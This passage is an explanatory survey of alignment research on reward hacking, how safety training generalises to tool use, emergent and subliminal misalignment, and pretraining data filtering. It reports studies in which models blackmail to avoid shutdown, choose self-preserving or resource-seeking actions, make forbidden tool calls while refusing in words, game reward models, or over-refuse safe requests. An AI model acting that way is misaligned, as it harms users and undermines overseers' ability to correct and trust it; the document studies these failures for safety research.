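The remedy was to keep only the 5% of comparisons with the lowest similarity scores, after adjusting for length. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant response tended to score lower than other pairs. Training on the filtered set raised refusal rates above their starting level. Keeping up to 15% worked about equally well, but refusals fell again when more were kept. Adding an imitation term also prevented the fall, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. This does not contradict Huang and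 colleagues, whose proof concerns a worst case in which the imitation term cannot distinguish between two policies.

### Picking one of many candidates

Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In *best-of-N* selection, the language model writes N responses and a program returns the one with the highest score. This limits how far the result can move from the reference model, because the program can only return a response that the model has written. Selection can make a response at most N times as likely, so with 512 candidates, a one-in-a-million response is returned at most about 0.05% of the time.

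The limit doesn't help with more common flaws. Suppose the reward model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and match true quality, except that the top 1% of responses by score have a true quality of 0. A single response has an average quality of 0.49. Choosing the highest-scoring of 10 responses raises the average to 0.81, but choosing from 100 lowers it to 0.36, and choosing from 512 lowers it to less than 0.01.

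Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated the item. They prove that the average true quality changes direction at most once as N grows. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best N, about 10 in the example. Their method for finding it needs responses that have true scores as well as reward model scores.

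Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of unusual responses instead. They take the internal features that the reward model computes for a response, written T, and train a second, smaller network P to predict them. They train P on the language model's ordinary responses, without marking which are correct. On unfamiliar responses its predictions should be worse, so the size of the error serves as the penalty:

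$$\hat r_{\mathrm{cautious}}(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\|^2$$

They tested this with a three-billion-parameter language model on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and reasoning tasks outside mathematics (BigBench-Hard). They trained P only on responses to GSM8K problems. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Test | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 | Both, N = 512 |
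|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, adding the penalty recovered slightly more than the reward model had lost. On the two other tests, picking the most familiar response and ignoring the reward model worked best. The reward model's scores were evidently so poor on those tests that including them made the results worse.

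The design of the penalty mattered. When the researchers replaced the reward model's features with those of a random network, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 candidates never exceeded 74.9%. Larger versions of P predicted the features more accurately than small ones but did slightly worse, perhaps because they also predicted the features of unfamiliar responses well.

### Penalties for uncertain rewards

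As with value networks, developers can train several reward models and combine their scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three follow from one formula. They treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with a distribution p, and imagine an adversary who may replace p with a worse distribution Q but pays β times the KL divergence for doing so. The resulting reward is

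$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The formula approaches the average score as β grows, because the adversary can change less, and it approaches the lowest score as β goes to zero. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the result is exactly μ − σ²/(2β).

Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 1 and two give it −1. The mean is 0.6 and the variance 0.64.

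| β | Full formula | Mean minus variance/2β |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 |

At a β of 0.1, the variance rule gives a score far below the most critical model's, and nothing in the ten scores supports a value that low. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the rule as the default for small groups, because a few models are not enough to estimate the shape of the distribution. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

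They present a derivation but no experiments, and the method works only if the spread of scores reflects the reward models' real errors. Reward models trained on the same data may share an error, as value networks may, and the penalty is then close to zero. For simplicity, they also use the same β for the adversary and for the KL penalty on the language model, although the two control different things.

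A related derivation in the same paper reverses the sign of the uncertainty term. It treats the uncertain reward as evidence about which responses are best and averages over the uncertainty. If that uncertainty follows a bell curve, the result is μ + σ²/2β, which makes uncertain responses more attractive. The mathematics is consistent with either favoring or avoiding uncertain responses, so the developer has to choose on other grounds, such as how bad the worst response could be.

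### Common harms and unusual good answers

These penalties all measure how unfamiliar or uncertain a response is, and a harmful response need not be either. Before its DPO training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct did not refuse 25.6% of the unsafe requests. If it complies with some request at that rate, a policy that always complied would incur a KL penalty of 1.4β or a chi-squared penalty of about 1.5β. Both are small because the reference model already gives compliance substantial probability. Preventing compliance therefore requires a judgement that it is worse than refusal.

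A good response can also be unusual. In one example from Yu and colleagues, a wrong answer to a mathematics problem ranked first of 1,000 by the reward model's score, but 996th after the penalty for unusual answers. It was long and didn't end in the required format. Its drop was probably due more to the format than to the mistake, so a correct answer without the required ending might have dropped too. The method worked because the language model's typical answers to these problems were mostly right. Yu and colleagues expect it to work for safety tasks too, but their three tests measure only whether answers are correct. If the model's typical answers to a request are harmful, penalising unusual answers favours harmful ones.

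New judgements can provide information that the penalties don't. In the earlier example, 10,000 samples from the reference model have a 1% chance of containing the one-in-a-million response. After training with β at 0.05, nearly every sample is that response, and the first person to compare it with another would reject it. A robot corrects its overestimate of the ramp by falling, whereas people can read a bad response before it reaches a user. Huang and colleagues note that repeated rounds of feedback on new responses reduce the exploitation of reward-model errors, though collecting that feedback is expensive and often impractical.

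New samples help only if the judgements separate good from bad. The refusal pairs came from the models themselves, and training on them still made the models less safe. Liu, Shi and Sun describe how to choose comparisons that teach the reward model more. If a response's score is a weighted sum of its features φ, a comparison contributes information in proportion to

$$p\,(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}$$

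where p is the predicted chance that the first response wins and Δφ is the difference between the features of the two. Two similar refusals have a small Δφ, so the comparison contributes little. However, p comes from the reward model, which may be confidently wrong. If it overrates a harmful response by three points against an otherwise equal alternative, p is 95%, and the comparison appears only about a fifth as informative as one with even odds. A program that ranks comparisons by this formula could therefore put off the one that would reveal the mistake.

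## How do fine-tuned models act in situations their training left out?

The robot's log contains no information about the ramp. A language model does have information about what its fine-tuning data leave out, because its pretraining text describes blackmail, fraud and poisoning, along with their consequences and people's opinions of them. If someone asks whether blackmailing a colleague is wrong, the model will usually answer yes.

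A fine-tuned model has only probabilities for what to write next, which depend on the whole prompt and are never exactly zero. It stores no separate score for how bad an action such as blackmail is, so a developer can't look one up. A model that condemns blackmail in a discussion may still write a threatening email when it runs a company's inbox.

How a fine-tuned model acts in situations its training left out depends on how that training *generalises*, meaning how training in some situations changes behaviour in others. Suppose the fine-tuning data contain chats in which the model refuses to help with fraud. These chats fit the rule "don't help with fraud", but they also fit the rule "when a user in a chat asks for help with fraud, write an apology". Both rules give the same reply in every training chat, so the data can't separate them, just as the log couldn't separate the two warehouses.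 Once the model can make payments, the rules differ because only the first forbids making a payment that helps with fraud.

A tester can check what a model has learned by changing the setting while keeping the harm the same. If the model still refuses, it has probably learned something like a principle. If its behaviour changes with the format, a name or the length of the answers, it has probably learned a surface pattern. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, quoted in *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026), calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of AI alignment.

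### How harmless data can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can also weaken earlier safety training. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that chat models refused fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions, although fine-tuning on harmful data reduced refusals more.

A very small model shows how this can happen. Let h be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and suppose the model complies with probability

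$$P(\text{comply})=\sigma(b+wh)$$

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. With b = 2 and w = −5, it complies with 88% of harmless requests and 5% of harmful ones. A developer then fine-tunes it on harmless requests only, with a helpful answer to each. Every example has h = 0, so w drops out of the loss and stays at −5, while b rises. By the time b reaches 5, the model complies with 99% of harmless requests and also with 50% of harmful ones. Nothing in the data encouraged harm, but nothing protected the refusals either.

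If the fine-tuning data includes some harmful requests with refusals, the loss depends on w again, and a w of −8 would restore the old refusal rate. Federico Bianchi and colleagues reported in 2023 that a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the fine-tuning data, made LLaMA models substantially safer. That is hardly enough data to teach a model what fraud or poisoning is, so the examples more likely connect refusal to a distinction the model can already make.

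Bianchi and colleagues found that training on too many safety examples made models refuse safe requests that looked like unsafe ones. So the models had learned to respond to some surface features, such as alarming words, as well as whatever they learned about harm.

### From chat to tools

Developers now let language models act through *tool calls*, which are structured commands that other software carries out, for example to make a bank transfer or change a student's grade. A model can refuse a request in words and still make the tool call.

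In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on requests from finance, healthcare, education and law. They wrote each request in three versions: a plain chat message, a version for a model with tools, and a version with tools and added pressure to comply. They used fixed rules to check every tool call for 20 forbidden actions, such as a trade with no approval or a request for protected health data. For each model, they counted how many of the harmful requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe call in the version with tools but no added pressure.

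| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Refused requests that led to an unsafe call | The same, with a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Qwen refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat, then made an unsafe call for about 150 of those. The third column averages over three kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. The last column covers only the prompts with explicit safety constraints. False alarms explain little of the gap, because the rules flagged only 1.4 to 3.4% of the runs with harmless requests. But the tool versions also named particular tools, so either the change in wording or the change in setting could have weakened the refusals.

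Command R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called a tool for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. It stayed fairly safe by making few tool calls of any kind, so its low rate on harmful requests doesn't mean that it recognised the danger.

The researchers also measured the models' internal activity. They subtracted the average activity on harmless chat requests from the average on harmful ones to get a *refusal direction*. In four of the five models, activity along this direction fell when tools were present. Lower activity also predicted unsafe calls. In a random pair of one unsafe run and one safe run, the unsafe run had the lower activity 76 to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

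When the researchers restored the activity to its level in chat, between 13 and 90% of the unsafe calls disappeared. In most of these cases the model made no call, whereas a model that had applied a principle to its tools would have left out the protected data or asked for approval. Pushing harder along the same direction nearly eliminated unsafe calls, but only at strengths that also suppressed harmless tool use or garbled the output.

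These are small or older models, but in *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found a related failure in six leading ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. All six sometimes refused in their written answer after making the forbidden call. This happened 219 times even with safety reminders in the system prompt. When software blocked the forbidden calls, the models still attempted them at the same rate.

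### Teaching the answer or the reasons

Anthropic found a similar gap in its own training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the safety data for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools. In fictional tests, those models sometimes behaved very badly as agents. In one test, an AI learns from company emails that it will soon be shut down and that the person in charge is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair.

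The researchers considered whether some other part of training had encouraged this misbehavior. They concluded that the safety data mostly failed to cover such situations, and that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, where stories about AI often end badly. As evidence, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. A principle against sabotage would apply under any name, so part of the safety training was evidently tied to the character called Claude.

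To fix this, they first generated tens of thousands of situations similar to the tests and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it behaved well. They then tried the same kind of situation with responses that also explained the ethical reasons. Finally, they trained instead on chats in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

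| Training data | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Similar situations, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, good behaviour with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training a model to copy good behaviour in nearly the same situation as the test removed only a third of its misbehaviour. Training on advice chats worked as well as training on 28 times as much data about situations like the tests, even though the chats involved no tools and put no pressure on the model itself.

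The last two rows look equally good, but the models differed on a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on the advice data did best overall, while training on situations like the tests brought no such improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such situations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. Training on cases like the test therefore makes the test less useful, because a low score is no longer much evidence of how the model behaves in other situations.

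The advice result is the best evidence here that a model can learn something like a principle, because the training data showed users facing temptation in chat, while the test had the model face it during autonomous work. Claude drafted each training answer, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The topic of the data wasn't enough, since without that rewriting misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. But the rewritten answers could differ from the drafts in many ways besides their reasons, so the experiment doesn't prove that the reasons made the difference.

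Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories targeted blackmail. The models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they believe. Some of what they learned was apparently knowledge about a character, which they didn't always apply to themselves.

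Simply varying the exercises also helped. The researchers took ordinary chat exercises, in which a user makes a harmful request, and added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts. The model never needed the tools, but it improved faster on the agent tests than with the plain exercises. The additions keep the model from associating refusal with the absence of tools, which it can learn to do if every refusal in training happens without them.

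Stories about well-behaved AIs don't always have such an effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. The first was trained on 230,000 documents in which AIs choose the right action, the second on the same number in which they choose the wrong action, and the third on neither. All three then had the same training in reasoning, mathematics and coding. The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which had found that text about AI behaviour changes how smaller models behave.

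The three models ranked as expected on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. In most chat tests, the model trained on documents about good AIs scored about the same as the one trained on documents about bad AIs, and all three models had similar averages across the agent tests. On a test of concern for people's long-term well-being, the model trained on documents about bad AIs behaved better. This suggests that the documents taught the models how to answer questions about such scenarios but had little effect on their behavior elsewhere. However, OpenAI used only one kind of document and left out safety training, so its result doesn't contradict Anthropic's.

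Training against specific failures can also generalize further than Kutasov and colleagues found. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Those tests still measured the failure that the training targeted, whereas Kutasov and colleagues asked whether training against blackmail and sabotage also reduces other kinds of misbehaviour.

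Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, another Anthropic team was more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up prohibited actions.

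The two assessments are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues show that broad transfer is possible, while Lindsey's judgement is about how often developers get it. Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and reported which transferred best, mostly to fictional tests on mid-sized and small Claude models. They write that they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss.

### When narrow bad data spreads

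Bad behaviour learned in one area can spread to unrelated ones. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers in a general test from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on a test of honesty.

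If a model fine-tuned on bad financial advice also behaves badly on other subjects, it has learned more than a surface pattern. One explanation is that pretraining taught the model to imitate many kinds of character, and training on the bad advice makes some of them more likely. Suppose a model acts as a careful assistant 99.9% of the time and as a reckless character 0.1% of the time, and that a piece of risky advice is 20 times as likely to come from the reckless one. By Bayes' rule, three such pieces raise the probability of the reckless character from 0.1% to 89%, and that character is also reckless about medicine and code.

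Fine-tuning doesn't carry out this calculation, and a third character, careful except with money, would fit the data just as well. The explanation works only if general recklessness is easier for the model to represent than recklessness only with money. Several studies suggest that it is. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the effect after training on wrong answers in many fields, in reinforcement learning as well as imitation, and in models without safety training. It traced much of the effect to patterns of internal activity associated with misaligned characters, including one for a "toxic persona".

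Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared four open models before and after such fine-tuning. The fine-tuning strengthened features linked to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those linked to safety and to being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature in a normal model made up to 62% of its answers misaligned, and reversing such features in a misaligned model brought it nearly back to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found stories about villains and domination.

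Bad behaviour learned in fine-tuning also spreads unevenly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on questions before fine-tuning to partly predict which ones it would answer badly afterwards. So where bad behaviour appears depends partly on associations the model already had.

A small amount of further training might reverse the misalignment that fine-tuning causes. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that small amounts of harmless data did this, even when the data had nothing to do with ethics. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found the same rapid recovery, but traced it largely to differences in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. They also found no internal measure that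 consistently predicted when misalignment would start.

This weakens the case for quick recovery more than the case for the spread, which the same researchers reproduced. It also means that an unplanned feature like length can be mistaken for a change of character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that completely removing certain internal directions during training prevented the misalignment, which didn't return during a second pass through the data. That is stronger evidence for a shared internal cause than a change in the answers alone. Other researchers tried a milder penalty on similar features, but it had stopped working by the second pass.

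### Traits that the data never shows

In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the training data contain no sign of the trait they pass on, whereas in emergent misalignment a reader can see that the data are bad. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The experimenter instructs a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and has it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter removes answers that contain anything except numbers and separators. A "student" copy of the model then trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers without seeing the instruction. The student names cats as its favourite animal more often than it did before training.

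The instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. To copy those picks, the student may shift its internal activity in the same direction as the instruction did, and that shift also favours cats. Whether this happens depends on how the student learns. Nief and colleagues used *LoRA*, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a small correction to it:

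$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank r limits how complicated the correction BA can be, and α sets its size. In Qwen2.5-7B, the preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and those for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins never transferred. The effects were weak at much lower or higher ranks, and they disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. A student that can change all its weights can apparently match the numbers without taking on the preference.

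The effect also depended on the system prompt. In the tests for wolves, the model mentioned them in 8.9% of answers before training. Students trained and tested with Qwen's standard prompt mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of answers. When the researchers left the prompt out of the test, the rate never exceeded about 13%. Training and testing with a prompt that named ChatGPT raised the rate to 97.9%. For cats and eagles, turning on the learned correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt reproduced most of the effect, and turning it on everywhere except that word produced almost none.

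The student had therefore learned to respond to a particular word in its instructions, which is a clear surface pattern, rather than acquiring a general love of wolves or cats. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. This is well supported for the open models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't publish how that service trains models, so outsiders can't check whether the same explanation applies there.

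A developer who trains a student model on another model's output can't show that the student is safe just by reading every example and finding no wrongdoing, because the traits of the model that wrote the data also matter. The student also needs to be tested under the system prompt used in training, since a trait that appears in half the answers with that prompt may almost never appear without it.

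## Should training data include harmful examples?

A developer can keep examples of wrongdoing out of the fine-tuning data, but the pretraining text contains many. Filtering can reduce the number. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer that removed sexual content and personal data before pretraining and plans to add filters for other specific harms later.

The argument for removing harmful examples is that pretraining makes a model more likely to write the kinds of things it has read, and that a model can't repeat a recipe it has never read. The argument for including them is that a dataset without insults, for example, contains no evidence that insults are bad, so a model trained on it may fail to recognise one, and later safety training may have little to build on.

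Filters also remove harmless text, and they do so unevenly. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven common filters on samples of web pages. One widely used list of offensive words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women but only 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Two filters that select for quality instead removed more mentions of men.

### Toxic text can make toxicity easier to suppress

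A language model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some concepts share directions in its internal activity. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, measure this sharing, or *entanglement*, as

$$E_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

where v_i is the direction for concept i, with length 1. Suppose the direction for toxicity has an inner product of 0.8 with the direction for medical terms. Pushing the model's activity one unit away from toxicity then also moves it 0.8 units away from medicine, which may spoil its answers about health. With an inner product of 0.3, the side effect is much smaller. In a tiny network that had to fit 12 features into 4 dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, and adding examples of them brought them down towards the average.

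The researchers then trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language. The posts made up 0 to 25% of the total. Simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of the 25% model than from that of the model trained only on clean text. Accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on average, but more of the model's components became very good detectors.

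To use this, they took the 30 components that detected toxicity best and shifted their activity away from toxicity while the model was writing, a method called *steering*. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one standard set of prompts.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
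| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained partly on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model without treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. Steering worked best when 4chan made up 10% of the data, and DPO's score rose again at 20%. The 2.6 is less impressive because strong steering also made that model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering hardly affected prediction in either model, so comparing 36.3 with 16.3 is fairer.

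The last two rows are relevant to whether a model can learn from rejected answers. After fine-tuning on good answers alone, the two models were less than 2 points apart. After DPO, which also uses rejected answers, they were 11 points apart. Perhaps a model can learn more from a rejected answer if it already represents what is wrong with that answer. But the preference data was a general collection, so most rejections were probably for reasons other than toxicity.

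*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested how the choice of pretraining data affects models' willingness to help with harmful requests. The researchers scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of that text. They then gave all the models the same kind of safety training, after which the models complied with almost no harmful requests. When the researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, their refusals weakened, as often happens after fine-tuning on harmless data.

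| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered after the mathematics |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus mildly harmful text rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on the most harmful text | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why such things are wrong | 20.0% |

Removal alone made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think this is because the model wasn't trained on unsafe patterns, but a strict filter also removes many ordinary facts and styles of writing, so the five-point rise could have other causes. The later rows are stronger evidence, although they don't show whether the model understands what makes a request harmful, since it may refuse more readily just because it was trained on many thousands of refusals.

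### Why knowledge differs from conduct

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) got much better results from filtering. They wanted models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons, and used harmless biology questions as a stand-in for that knowledge. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list of risky words, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a version for the last stage of training, they ran flagged documents through a classifier and kept those it judged harmless.

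On multiple-choice questions that were hard to guess, a model with 6.9 billion parameters scored 43% when trained on unfiltered data and 35% when trained on filtered data, where guessing gives 25%. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering didn't affect their general abilities. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring back any of the knowledge.

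O'Brien and colleagues then attacked two of the models from *Safety Pretraining*. The model trained on filtered data was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than the one trained on unfiltered data, and it was much more vulnerable to a prompt containing examples of compliance with harmful requests. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from few documents, but fails for propensities such as rudeness or willingness to comply.

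Filtering training data is plausibly better at removing knowledge of a dangerous procedure than at preventing a model from complying with harmful requests. As a rough calculation, suppose a procedure has ten steps with ten reasonable options each. A model that has never read it has one chance in ten billion of guessing the whole procedure, so an attacker has to supply the missing text. Complying with a request, however, can begin with "Sure" instead of "Sorry", and both words are common in harmless text. No filter can remove the model's ability to write "Sure", so a small change in probabilities is enough to restore compliance.

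The hypothesis came after the results it explains, and the two sets of models differ in size, in how their data was filtered and in how they were tested. The hypothesis also has a practical limit, because a filtered model with a search tool could look up what it doesn't know. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage with the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it well.

### Removing words instead of documents

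Dangerous details often appear in documents that are otherwise useful. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They used a small classifier to mark the medical tokens. In one version, they replaced these tokens with a placeholder. In another, they left them in place but didn't train the model to predict them.

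Filtering medical text out of the training data became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Replacing medical tokens with a placeholder left the largest model predicting medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents left it equal to an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. Replacing tokens slightly weakened the model's performance in biology, the subject closest to medicine, but not in the other subjects.

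A model that knows no medicine can still learn to refuse medical questions. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer others. The model trained with the placeholder refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no noticeable rise in refusals of other questions. The model trained without the medical documents did poorly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

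Their explanation is that the model only has to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, just as the robot refuses the ramp because it has no record of one. This works as long as the developer wants the model to refuse everything in the removed subject. But internal classifiers had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease in the filtered models, so a developer could hardly teach such a model to answer questions about one and refuse questions about the other. Toxicity is also harder, because an insult often combines familiar words in a new way.

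### Harm put together from safe parts

A model can learn even precise knowledge that was removed from its training data if the remaining text implies it. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) invented a set of facts about drugs and their effects. They treat a warning that drug B leads to heart failure as safe, since patients need to know about side effects. The reversed statement, that drug B is a way to cause heart failure, counts as harmful.

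A small model trained on data with all the harmful statements removed refused direct requests for harm. But when an attacker supplied the first word of its answer, it gave harmful answers 31% of the time, and after harmless fine-tuning the rate was 43%. It had inferred the reversed facts from the warnings still in the data. Removing the warnings as well brought both rates close to zero but reduced accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%.

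Rewriting the harmful statements as descriptions of dangerous behaviour was worse than deleting them, with rates of 43% and 62%, although rewriting had helped in *Safety Pretraining*. The results may differ because a rewritten statement still connects the drug with the harm. If so, rewriting can improve a model's behaviour without removing its dangerous knowledge.

*No Safe Dose* (2026) reports a similar effect in image generators. Generators trained on no unsafe images still produced some, apparently by combining elements of safe ones. When the training data was real photographs, the rate was 23.1%. Later fine-tuning on safe images raised the rate for every model, including those first trained on the cleanest data.

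### Stories about AI systems

To influence how AI systems behave, a developer can filter discussion of AI out of the training data or add more of it. Tice and colleagues tried both with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on about 550 billion tokens. They wrote 4,174 questions that put an AI in a difficult position and offer two actions, one of which is misaligned but has some appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. In one, an AI must design its successor and choose whether to make it loyal to its developers or to the AI's own goals.

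For 2,671 of the questions, which were based on articles and similar material, the researchers generated thousands of documents about an AI in the same kind of situation. The AI takes the aligned action in one set of documents and the misaligned action in the other. The documents also explain why the AI avoided the alternative. The researchers held back the remaining questions, which were based on textbooks, and generated no documents for them.

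| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus stories of aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding aligned stories helped much more, even though the stories made up only about 1% of the training text and that model was also trained on all the web's gloomy writing about AI. After fine-tuning and DPO, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model without the stories still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with them.

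An aligned story often includes the harmful option. For example, the AI considers deceiving its developers, and the story explains why it decides not to. The filtered model was trained on almost no text about such choices, good or bad, so its 31% reflects whatever it learned from writing about people. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons, because it included no version in which the AI behaves well without explanation.

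The misaligned stories had no effect on the held-out questions, and after the later training, the model trained on them chose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target, as with the toxic text. But when they added misaligned stories near the end of pretraining, some of the increase in misalignment remained after the later training.

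Models trained on the aligned stories only in the last 1% of pretraining made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after the later training, compared with 13.2% for models trained on them throughout. A developer could therefore add the stories to an existing model rather than pretrain a new one. Scores on tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

These results all come from questions with two answer choices. When OpenAI later tested the same documents on a larger model, it found little effect outside such questions. Tice and colleagues also found that aligned stories did not prevent emergent misalignment. The evidence that aligned stories change how a model behaves in actual use is therefore much weaker than the fall from 45% to 9% suggests.

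### Showing harm without training the model to repeat it

Ordinary pretraining uses the same loss for every token, so a model that reads an insult also learns to write it. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, separate the two. Their method, SLUNG, labels each token as risky or safe and minimises

$$L=-\sum_{i\ \text{safe}}\log p(x_i|x_{<i})-\sum_{i\ \text{risky}}f(x_i|x_{<i})$$

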